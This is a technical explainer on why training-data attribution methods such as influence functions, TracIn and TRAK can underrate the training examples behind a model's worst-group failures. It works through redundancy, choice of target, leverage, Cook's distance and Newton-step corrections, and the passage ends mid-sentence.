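# Why training-data attribution can underrate the examples behind worst-group failures

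## Worst-group error and the attribution of model behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution traces a machine learning model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method gives each example a score that estimates how much it contributed to a particular behaviour, such as a wrong answer about one photograph. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data and choose which data to keep. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea, which predates modern machine learning, to statisticians who studied how outliers distort a fitted line.

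Training-data attribution might also help engineers repair models. Many models do well on average but badly on one part of the population, often because they rely on a pattern that holds for most of the training data but fails for the rest. If certain training examples cause the failure, an engineer who identified them could remove them or collect more data to offset them. Whether attribution scores can identify those examples depends on how the failure arises and what the scores estimate.

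### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A *group* is a subpopulation on which researchers measure a model's performance separately. In the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and each combination of bird type and background is a group. They made the images by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, with the remaining 5% of each over the other background.

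The background is a *spurious feature*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in all groups. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) likewise defines a group as a combination of the label and a spurious attribute, which does not causally affect the label.

*Majority examples* are training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, such as a gull over the ocean. *Minority examples* are those in which it disagrees, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) codes the label y and the spurious attribute a as +1 or −1, so majority examples have a = y and minority examples have a = −y. For tasks with more than two classes, *Challenges and Opportunities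 in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction within each class. If a spurious feature appears in most examples of a class, those examples are the majority and the rest of the class is the minority.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the defined groups. Average accuracy usually weights each group by its share of the training data, so it can almost completely hide poor accuracy on a small group. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training examples show waterbirds on land. A model could misclassify every bird in that group and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

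Sagawa and colleagues measured the gap on three datasets with standard networks and training. In CelebA, the model has to recognise hair colour in celebrity portraits. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
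|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Even in the worst group, these networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so their failure on minority examples showed only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) informally call this memorising, meaning that the network fits the minority examples through patterns that do not carry over to other members of the group. When they put a strong penalty on large weights, the failure was different. The Waterbirds network then classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples and 21.3% of its test examples correctly, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

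A model with poor worst-group accuracy may fit its minority training examples perfectly or may misclassify most of them. This matters for attribution because many scores depend on how badly the model fits an example. In the limiting case, which Surner and colleagues call perfect spurious correlation, some groups are missing from the training data, so an attribution method has no minority examples to score.

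### The effect of removing training examples

Every attribution score refers to a *target*, the quantity whose change the method attributes to training examples. The target might be the model's output on one image, or its loss on all waterbirds on land. The *actual effect* of a set of training examples is the change in the target that follows from removing the set and retraining the model. Write D for the training data, S for the set, θ(D) for the parameters that training on D produces, and f for the target. The actual effect is then

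$$f(\theta(D \setminus S)) - f(\theta(D)).$$

If f is the loss on one group, a negative value means that the group does better without the set. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive score marks an example whose presence raises the output. Hammoudeh and Lowd call any collection of training examples removed together a "group", but "set" is safer because it avoids confusion with the groups in worst-group accuracy.

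Retraining can measure an actual effect, but it takes too much compute for all but small models, since scoring n examples one at a time requires n + 1 training runs. Neural networks need even more runs. Two runs on identical data with different random seeds can give noticeably different models, and this variation easily hides the effect of one example, so one has to average over many runs per example. There are also far more sets to score than single examples. A dataset of 100 examples contains about 75 million different sets of five.

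Attribution methods usually score each training example separately and add these scores to get the score of a set. This assumption, *additivity*, is explicit in some methods. It is implicit in methods based on influence functions because, as Park and colleagues note, a first-order approximation in the weights of the training examples is additive.

The loss on a group is an average over its test examples, so the actual effect on the group is exactly the average of the actual effects on those examples. However, adding up the effects of individual training examples may not give their combined effect, because two near-copies may each have almost no effect alone but a large effect together, which statisticians call masking.

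### How attribution methods estimate the effect

Attribution methods differ in what they require from the user. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between users who can rerun the training algorithm, users who have checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) and users who have only the finished model.

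**Deletion diagnostics** come from regression analysis. The simplest is the leave-one-out effect, the actual effect of removing a single example. Cook's distance looks at the fitted coefficients instead of a prediction, and condenses the change in all of them after one deletion into a single scaled number. (Hammoudeh and Lowd use the name for the unscaled change itself.) In linear regression nobody has to refit anything to obtain these quantities, because exact formulas exist, and two properties of the example recur in them:

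- The *residual* is the gap between the example's label and the model's prediction for it.
- The *leverage*, written h, measures how strongly the example's own label determines its fitted value. If the label rises by one unit and one refits the model, the fitted value rises by h. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and tends to be high for examples whose inputs are unlike the rest.

Several early outlier tests used the residual alone and picked the example with the largest one. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that this choice is right if the outlier's label comes from a distribution with a shifted mean, but that Cook and Weisberg proved it can be wrong if the distribution has a larger variance instead.

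**Influence functions** replace deletion by a derivative. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from robust statistics to machine learning. One asks how the fitted parameters would move if the weight of a training example z changed by an infinitesimal amount, and then extrapolates along a straight line until the example has no weight left. With n training examples, the estimate of the actual effect is

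$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters, L for the training loss and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Reading from the right, the gradient of the example's loss gives the direction and force with which the example pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for the resistance of the rest of the data: a pull in a direction in which the other examples hardly vary moves the parameters further. The gradient of the target then translates the movement of the parameters into a change in the target.

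The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, where both conditions hold. They took a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, then removed each training image in turn and retrained. The estimates closely matched the measured changes in loss. Deep networks violate the assumptions, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report experiments in which the accuracy of the estimates depended on the network's width, depth and regularisation. Wei and colleagues argue that, for a finished network, influence functions are better understood as estimating what would happen if training continued from the final parameters without the example. That is a different quantity from the actual effect of removing the example, which requires retraining from scratch.

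**Gradient similarity** methods estimate a training example's influence by following the course of training. The best known is TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). When gradient descent takes a small step on a training example, the loss on a test example falls by approximately the step size times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. TracIn adds up these products over the training run, in practice over a handful of checkpoints. Training examples with positive totals, called proponents, lowered the test loss, and those with negative totals, called opponents, raised it. On a small digit-recognition network, the first-order estimate of the change in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978 with the true change.

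However, the totals divide up the change in loss between the start and end of training, and do not directly estimate the effect of retraining without the example. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, since deleting one copy would probably change nothing. A variant that needs less computation uses the dot product at the final checkpoint only.

**Linear predictors of model output** estimate the effect of training data from experiments. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on a chosen test example. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from a list of zeros and ones marking which training examples were in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the predictions for fresh random subsets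 agreed almost perfectly with the average output of networks trained on those subsets. A good fit can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

TRAK is designed to make similar predictions using a few models. Park and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, which turns the problem into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. They compress the gradients with a random projection and apply a simplified version of a classical formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression. One factor in this formula is a form of the example's residual. They then average over several models and set the smallest scores to zero.

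A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), covers models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that the deletion formula adds negligible error. The linear approximation adds considerable error, but TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. It can lose this ability if it uses too few projection dimensions.

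### A running example

A very small regression lets us compare such scores with the actual effect by exact calculation. It has 100 training examples, all with label 1, and two features. The core feature is 0.1 in every example, so it always points weakly towards the correct label. The spurious feature is strong, equalling +1 in 95 majority examples and −1 in 5 minority examples.

The sign of the model's score decides the predicted class. Flipping the signs of the features and the label together for half of the examples in a single-label dataset yields two classes and four groups without changing the fitted weights, so the dataset is not the trivial classification problem it may look like. The weights stay the same because the model has no constant term. Each example therefore affects the fit only through products of its features with one another and with its label, and flipping all the signs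 leaves those products unchanged.

The model is a ridge regression with penalty 1. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared residuals plus the sum of squared weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(y_i - w_{\text{core}}\,x_{i,\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{i,\text{spu}}\right)^2 + w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations, one per weight:

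$$2\,w_{\text{core}} + 9\,w_{\text{spu}} = 10, \qquad 9\,w_{\text{core}} + 101\,w_{\text{spu}} = 90.$$

Their solution is a core weight of 200/121, about 1.65, and a spurious weight of 90/121, about 0.74. The core weight is larger, but it multiplies a feature of size 0.1, so it adds only 0.165 to the score.

A ridge regression on the core feature alone would classify every example in the same data correctly, with a weight of 5 and a score of 0.5 for each example. But its objective would be 50, compared with about 16.5 for the weights above. Bringing the scores close to 1 through the core feature takes a weight near 10, which incurs a large penalty. The spurious feature does the same for 95 of the 100 examples with a weight below 1.

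Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper used a larger synthetic dataset with the same design. It had 3,000 examples, 90% of them majority examples, and 100 core and 100 spurious features. Its core features were weak because they were noisy, whereas here they are weak because of their small scale and the penalty. The small regression also resembles the heavily penalised Waterbirds network more than the standard one, because it does not fit its minority examples. It gives majority examples a score of 0.165 + 0.744 = 0.909, close to their label of 1, and minority examples a score of 0.165 − 0.744 = −0.579. It misclassifies all five minority examples, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, although its average accuracy is 95%.

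## What it means for training examples to be responsible for a group's failure

The ridge regression in the running example misclassifies all five of its minority examples. On the simplest account, a set of training examples is responsible for this failure if removing the set and retraining the model makes the failure disappear. Such a set is a *decisive set*. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) applies this idea to individual predictions, searching for the smallest set whose removal would flip a given prediction. Whether a failure has any decisive sets, and how large they are, depends on how the failure arose.

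### Small clusters, redundant majorities and missing minorities

A few unusual examples can distort a model that would otherwise be sound. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 points scattered around a line with slope −1 and added ten points far to the right of the others and well above that line. Ordinary least squares (linear regression without a penalty) gives a slope of −0.99 without the ten points and 0.52 with them, so about 1% of the data reverses the slope's sign.

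Neural networks can also learn a spurious feature from very few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. When the pattern was strong random noise, three altered images were enough for the networks to associate it with the class. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but fell significantly on test images with the pattern.

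The examples responsible for a group's failure may be only some of those that contain the spurious feature. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class. When they chose images that were easy for a network to learn without the line, the trained network hardly relied on the line. When they chose the hardest images, the network relied on it heavily and misclassified many images of another class as this one when those images contained the line.

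The running example has no such cluster. Removing one of its 95 majority examples raises the score of the minority examples from −0.5785 to −0.5778. That score becomes positive only after 89 of the 95 are removed, and no smaller decisive set exists. Since the majority examples are identical, any 89 of them form a decisive set. The majority examples together produce the failure, though each has little effect alone.

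In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove an extreme version of this for an idealised model. Their dataset consists of blocks of interchangeable examples, and the model can learn everything in a block from any one of them. If every block has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same point with a small synthetic dataset, where the only example with a non-zero leave-one-out effect is the one that is alone in its cluster. Both papers are about useful examples, but the reasoning applies equally to harmful ones.

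One can also describe the failure in the running example as a shortage of minority data. Adding 15 minority examples to the existing five, while leaving the majority examples unchanged, makes the minority score positive. If there were no minority examples, deleting training examples could not repair the failure, because every model trained on one or more of the majority examples would give minority inputs a negative score.

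When a training set has some minority examples but too few, deleting majority examples can compensate for the shortage. A common method is to discard majority examples at random, even if nothing is wrong with them, until all groups are the same size. In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues did this with the CelebA portraits, using a network large enough to fit all its training data, and reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

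Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, analyse when discarding examples to equalise group sizes helps linear classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The outermost training examples determine where such a classifier puts its boundary. If the features have tails, as in a Gaussian distribution, a larger sample reaches further out, so the larger groups distort the boundary and equal group sizes restore its symmetry. If the features have a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, extra examples barely extend the sample and discarding them makes no difference. Majority examples can therefore harm the worst group even if every label is correct, depending on the shape of the distribution. If the actual effect of some examples is harmful, deleting them would help, but they are not necessarily defective.

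### How the target decides the answer

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) deliberately leaves the choice of target open, but this choice can determine whether the same examples appear helpful or harmful. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes a crowdworker whose 35,000 examples for a text dataset had a large negative influence on the test set overall. Those examples improved performance in the fiction genre and lowered it in many others, although the crowdworker had contributed roughly equally to each genre.

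Averages favour large groups in a way that is easy to calculate. If group g makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the test data, and an example improves the loss of that group by $\Delta_g$, then it improves the average loss by

$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\Delta_g .$$

Suppose a training example lowers the loss by 0.01 on a group with 99% of the test data and raises it by 0.5 on a group with the other 1%. The average loss falls by 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049, so the example counts as helpful on average, although it harms the small group fifty times as much, per test example, as it helps the large one. The average loss would rise only if the small group's loss rose by more than 0.99. If both groups had equal weight, the average loss would rise by (0.5 − 0.01)/2 = 0.245, and the example would count as harmful.

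This calculation has no estimation error, so a more accurate attribution method would give the same misleading answer. The weighting also applies to *Shapley values*, which score an example by its average contribution over all possible orders of assembling the training set. *Data Shapley* (2019) requires an example's values for separate test points to add up to its value for all of them together. Selecting data without attention to groups also has practical risks. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing algorithms for pruning training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

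Attribution could instead target worst-group performance directly, but this causes two difficulties. First, the worst group can change. Removing all 95 majority examples from the running example raises the minority score from −0.58 to +0.83, but majority inputs then get a score of −0.82, so worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after. A first-order estimate misses this change because the derivative of a maximum over groups depends only on the group that is currently worst. Second, according to *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu et al., 2025), following this derivative is inefficient when several groups have high error rates. The paper's method therefore spreads the weight across groups and adjusts it as the error rates change.

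The other difficulty is that accuracy changes in jumps. In the running example, removing the first 88 majority examples leaves accuracy on the minority group at zero, and removing the 89th raises it to 100%. Influence functions need a differentiable target, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) assumes in its problem definition. The derivative of accuracy is zero almost everywhere, so an influence function for accuracy would give nearly every example a score of zero, however strongly that example affected the model.

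For these reasons, researchers usually attribute a smooth quantity. The simplest is the loss on one fixed group, but the user then has to check the other groups after retraining. Another is a smoothed maximum of the group losses, which covers all groups but gives more weight to those with higher loss. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach.

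Either choice requires someone to define the groups first. Jain and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some division of the data, since one can put all its errors into a single group. The question of which examples cause the worst-group failure therefore has no definite answer until someone decides which groups matter.

### Kinds of attribution failure

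An attribution score can mislead in four ways:

- *Wrong size*: the estimate has the right sign but is much larger or smaller than the actual effect. In the running example, adding up the effects of 89 single deletions predicts that the minority score will rise by 0.07. Deleting the 89 examples together raises it by 0.60.
- *Wrong order*: the method ranks a less influential example or set above a more influential one.
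- *Wrong sign*: a harmful example gets a score that marks it as helpful, or the reverse.
- *Wrong target*: the score is accurate for a quantity other than the one that matters to the user, as with the example that helped on average and harmed the 1% group.

Which of these errors matters depends on how the scores are used. If a method reported half of every actual effect, an engineer could still use it to choose which examples to delete first, but not to judge whether the deletions would be enough. Scoring effects on the wrong quantity is harder to notice than the other errors, because retraining will confirm the scores as long as the engineer measures that same quantity.

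Huang and colleagues define failure for an analyst who wants to know whether some small fraction of the data, at most 1% by default, determines a conclusion. In their case the conclusion is the sign of a regression coefficient. Since there are far too many sets to test one by one, the analyst has to rely on an approximation, which can fail in two ways:

- A *failure without re-run* occurs when a small decisive set exists but the method reports that there is none.
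- A *failure with re-run* occurs when a small decisive set exists, but removing the set that the method names and refitting the model does not change the conclusion.

Their dataset with ten outlying points produces both. They tested two methods that add up single-example scores, one using influence functions and the other using the exact effect of deleting each example. Each method selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points as the worst ten to remove, and correctly predicted that the slope would stay positive after refitting without them. Because the second method used exact single-deletion effects, its error came entirely from adding them.

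A failure without re-run means that the method underestimates the effect of a decisive set. If it still ranks that set first, one refit will reveal the mistake. A failure with re-run means that the order is also wrong, because the method has ranked a set that does not change the conclusion above one that does. Huang and colleagues worry about underestimates more than overestimates because a refit quickly disproves a false alarm, whereas an analyst who hears that no decisive set exists may stop looking.

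To apply the definitions to a failing group, we could take the conclusion to be that the model misclassifies the group, but the definitions were made for small clusters. In the running example, the smallest decisive set has 89 of the 100 examples. A method that reports no decisive set within 1% of the data is therefore correct, even though the redundant majority causes the failure.

### Two duplicates, either of which suffices

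Suppose that a training set contains two identical examples and that the model fails on some group whenever at least one of them is present. Suppose also that the failure adds exactly 1 to the group's loss. Removing either example changes nothing, and removing both lowers the loss by 1. Each example has an actual effect of zero, yet nothing else in the dataset causes the failure. (In a regression the effect of deleting one duplicate is usually small instead of exactly zero, and an exact formula gives its size.)

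Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has more than enough causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so no voter counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Chockler and Halpern instead ask whether a voter could have changed the result if some of the others had voted differently. If five of the others had voted for the opponent, the candidate would have won 6–5, and any one of the remaining supporters could have reversed the result by switching.

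They then define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6. Each of the two duplicates has a degree of 1/2, because deleting one copy makes the outcome depend on the other.

The Shapley value of each duplicate is also 1/2. In half of all orders, a given copy is added to the training set before the other and causes the whole failure, and in the other half it is added after and contributes nothing. The two measures agree partly by coincidence, since Shapley values divide up a total and degrees of responsibility do not. In the 11–0 election, each vote has a Shapley value of 1/11, so the eleven values add up to 1, whereas the eleven degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6.

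*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that when credit is split, somebody who copies an entire dataset receives half of its value without adding any information. Similarly, when blame is split, a harmful example can look less harmful merely because someone has copied it. With 100 copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.01, and an engineer who removes only high-scoring examples may leave them all in place.

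Assigning responsibility is more complicated if only one of the copies caused the failure. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, but he is not a cause, so his degree of responsibility is 0 while Suzy's is 1/2. A regression solved exactly has no such sequence of events, but gradient descent does. A method that follows training, such as TracIn, might therefore assign more of the blame to the copy processed first, even though removing either one and retraining would have the same effect.

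Researchers who disable parts of a neural network one at a time have the same problem with backup components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that they cannot be sure of finding the whole mechanism unless they test every combination of parts. For the two duplicates, a leave-one-out score of zero correctly gives the effect of deleting one copy, but two zeros don't imply that deleting both would have no effect. No additive scores could match both the single and joint deletions, because each score would have to be 0 to match the single deletions, and the two would have to add up to 1 to match the joint deletion.

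## Residual and leverage: how a single example's influence is underestimated

An attribution score can be wrong about a single example even if the data contain no duplicate of it. This error is easiest to see in linear regression, where one can compare the influence function with the exact effect of deleting each example.

### From a change of label to a deletion

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples, and y the list of their labels. Least squares gives the coefficients $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, which are linear in the labels. If the label of example i rises by one unit, the coefficients move by $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$, and the prediction for a test input z moves by

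$$a_i = z^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i .$$

If z is the training example itself, $a_i$ is the leverage $h_i$. Huang and colleagues study one coefficient instead of a prediction, and they call the corresponding quantity a leverage-like term.

Write $r_i$ for the residual, the label minus the fitted value. When one deletes example i, the influence function estimates that the prediction for z changes by

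$$-\,a_i\,r_i .$$

The score is therefore small if the prediction hardly depends on the example's label or if the model fits the example closely. In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove that influence has the same product form for logistic and Poisson losses, including in neural networks trained until the gradient is zero. In all these models, an example that is fitted exactly has a score of zero. They also interpret deleting an example as equivalent, to first order, to moving its label to the model's current fitted value.

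An actual deletion corresponds to a larger move. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the value that the model would predict for the example if it had trained on all the others. If the example had this label, the model trained on the others would already fit it perfectly, so including it would change nothing. Deleting the example is therefore equivalent to changing its label from $y_i$ to $\tilde y_i$. This change moves the fitted value from $\hat y_i$ to $\tilde y_i$, and by the definition of leverage it moves it by $h_i$ times the change in the label:

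$$\tilde y_i - \hat y_i = h_i\,(\tilde y_i - y_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y_i - \tilde y_i = \frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The exact effect of the deletion on the prediction for z is then

$$-\,\frac{a_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The same formula holds for ridge regression if one adds the penalty to the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$.

Suppose a model fitted to the other data predicts 0 for an example whose label is 10 and whose leverage is 0.9. Including the example raises its fitted value to 9 and leaves a residual of only 1. The influence function approximates the deletion by changing the label from 10 to 9, which would lower the fitted value by 0.9. Actually deleting the example lowers it by 9. The estimated change is a tenth of the actual change for this prediction and for every other. The example's pull on the fit shrinks its residual, which lowers its influence score.

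Since 1 − h is positive, the influence function always gets the sign of a single deletion's effect right here. It would also rank examples correctly if they all had the same leverage, but unequal leverage can change the order. An example with leverage 0.5 has a larger actual effect than one with leverage 0.1 whenever its influence score is more than about 56% (0.5/0.9) of the other's. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) use the exact formula to challenge the common view that influence functions are accurate in linear models.

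The factor 1/(1 − h) fully corrects the estimate only when the target is linear in the coefficients, as a prediction is. For a squared loss, a first-order estimate also ignores the curvature of the loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) derives the size of this second error for an example's own loss, because an attacker can use the change in that loss to infer whether the example was in the training data. At a leverage of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that deleting the example raises its loss by 99 times the squared residual. The influence function estimates an increase of only 1.8 times the squared residual, or 18 times after the leverage correction. An engineer who wants the effect on a group's loss can avoid the second error by first calculating the new coefficients and then evaluating the loss with them.

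### Cook's distance

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a diagnostic that takes leverage into account. For a regression with p coefficients and an estimated noise variance of $s^2$, Cook's distance is

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{r_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}} .$$

The quantity $t_i$ is the *studentised residual*, the residual divided by its standard error. High-leverage examples pull the fit towards themselves, so their residuals vary less, and dividing by the standard error corrects for this. The second factor measures how much the example's position lets it move the fit.

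Cook illustrated the formula with four hypothetical examples and asked which was most likely to be critical. Their values, with a noise variance of 1, are as follows.

| Leverage | Residual | Studentised residual | p × Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4.50 | 5.20 | 9 |

The last residual is 14 times the first, yet deleting any one of the four examples moves the fit equally far. In a regression with three coefficients and 27 examples, each deletion would move the coefficients to the edge of their 95% confidence region. Cook suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, the coefficients should stay well within a confidence region of about 10% after each deletion.

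Cook also applied the diagnostic to a well-known dataset on employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest studentised residual, but deleting it changed the fit much less than deleting 1951, which had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage. An analyst who checked residuals and leverage separately would not have singled out 1951.

Cook's distance corrects for leverage, but it does not measure harm to a group. It is the sum of the squared changes in the fitted values of all training examples when one example is removed, divided by the constant $p s^2$. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so reversing the sign of an example's residual reverses its effect on every prediction but leaves its Cook's distance the same. An example that harms a group can therefore have the same distance as one that helps it equally.

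Like the average loss, the sum of squared shifts gives a small group little weight. Suppose that deleting one example shifts the fitted values of ten minority examples by 0.5 and leaves 990 others unchanged, while deleting another shifts all 1,000 by 0.06. The sums are 2.5 and 3.6, so the second example ranks higher, although deleting the first shifts the minority group's fitted values about eight times as far.

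A sufficiently small Cook's distance does limit how far any prediction can move. Cook gives a version of the measure for a single prediction and shows that it never exceeds p times the ordinary distance. But this version is the square of the prediction's movement divided by its standard error, which is large for inputs that resemble few training examples. If p times Cook's distance is 0.09, a prediction with a standard error of 0.1 can move by at most 0.03, whereas one with a standard error of 1 can move by up to 0.3. The limit is therefore loosest for the kinds of input that are rare in the training data. Determining how a deletion affects a particular group requires calculating the signed change in that group's predictions or loss.

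### How an extreme outlier escapes the influence function

Huang and colleagues constructed a dataset in which a method that ignores leverage misses the only example that matters. They again drew 1,000 points around a line with slope −1, but this time added only one outlier, at x = y = 1,000,000. Adding it changes the least-squares slope from nearly −1 to nearly 1. They then tested whether each method could find the one point whose deletion would do most to reverse the sign of the slope.

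The influence function selected one of the 1,000 ordinary points and predicted that the slope would stay positive without it. Refitting without that point confirmed the prediction, so the analyst would have had no warning that deleting a different point reverses the slope. Computing the exact effect of deleting each point identified the outlier, as it must when only one point is to be deleted.

By a rough calculation, a line fitted to the ordinary points alone would predict about −1,000,000 at the outlier's position, which is 2,000,000 away from its actual value. But the outlier's leverage is only about a billionth below 1, so the line fitted to all the points passes within about 0.002 of it. Its influence score for the slope is therefore about 0.000000002, although deleting it changes the slope by 2. The ordinary points also have tiny scores because the outlier keeps the line nearly fixed,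 but their residuals are much larger, and nearly a fifth of them score higher than the outlier as candidates for lowering the slope.

Huang and colleagues also prove a result about outliers that assumes nothing about how the data were generated. They move one example away from the origin in a fixed direction and increase its label in proportion. As the distance grows, the example's influence score for every coefficient tends to zero. If the regression has more than one coefficient, the other examples' scores can tend to nonzero limits. With a single coefficient and no constant term, all the scores tend to zero, so the outlier could still rank first.

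Their three-example illustration is small enough to check by hand. The first has features (λ, 0) and label λ, where λ grows without limit. The second has features (3, 4) and label 2, and the third has features (5, 6) and label 3. The target is the second coefficient.

A very large λ forces the first coefficient to be 1. The second coefficient must then fit what remains of the other two labels, −1 and −2, from the features 4 and 6, which gives −16/52, or about −0.31. Without the outlier, coefficients of 0 and 0.5 fit both remaining examples exactly. Deleting the outlier thus changes the second coefficient from −0.31 to 0.5, yet the outlier's influence score tends to zero. The second example's score tends to a larger value, 0.018 in size, although deleting that example changes the coefficient by only 0.026.

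Hu and colleagues prove that the influence function can also rank the wrong example highest in less extreme data. In their construction, the labels follow a linear rule exactly except for two examples, which have different leverage and whose errors differ by a factor p. The target is the prediction for a weighted average of the two examples' inputs, with weights that also depend on p. For some value of p, the example with the highest influence score is not the one whose deletion changes the prediction most. The factor 1/(1 − h) is larger for the high-leverage example, so it can reverse the order when the two influence scores are close.

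The theorem shows that such failures exist but does not estimate how common they are. The errors and the test input were chosen to make the proof tractable, but the failure persists under small changes to the test input, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence.

### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

For models other than linear regression, the exact effect of a deletion usually has no formula. A better approximation than the influence function is the *Newton step*. After deleting a set S, one approximates the remaining training loss by a quadratic function around the current parameters and moves to the minimum of that function:

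$$\hat\theta_{S}^{\text{Newton}} = \hat\theta + H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss over the remaining examples. The influence function uses the same expression but with the Hessian of all the examples, including those in S, so the curvature from the deleted examples still limits the estimated change in the parameters. For squared loss, the quadratic approximation is exact, so the Newton step gives the same parameters as retraining. For other losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so some error remains.

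Newton steps require computing a new inverse Hessian for each set of examples, whereas influence functions can reuse one inverse for all sets. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives this extra computation as the reason researchers rarely use Newton steps at scale.

The same paper proves how much the Newton step's extra computation improves accuracy in logistic regression. It considers a simple setting with n examples and d Gaussian features, where d is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. When a single example is deleted, the Newton step's error is of order $d/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors, while the influence function differs from the Newton step by about $d^{3/2}/n^2$. The influence function's error is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. Since one deletion moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{d}/n$, the influence function's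 relative error is about $d/n$, which is also the average leverage.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper compromise. They calculate a separate Newton step for each single example and, for a set, add up the steps of its members. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence score by 1 − h, with the leverage

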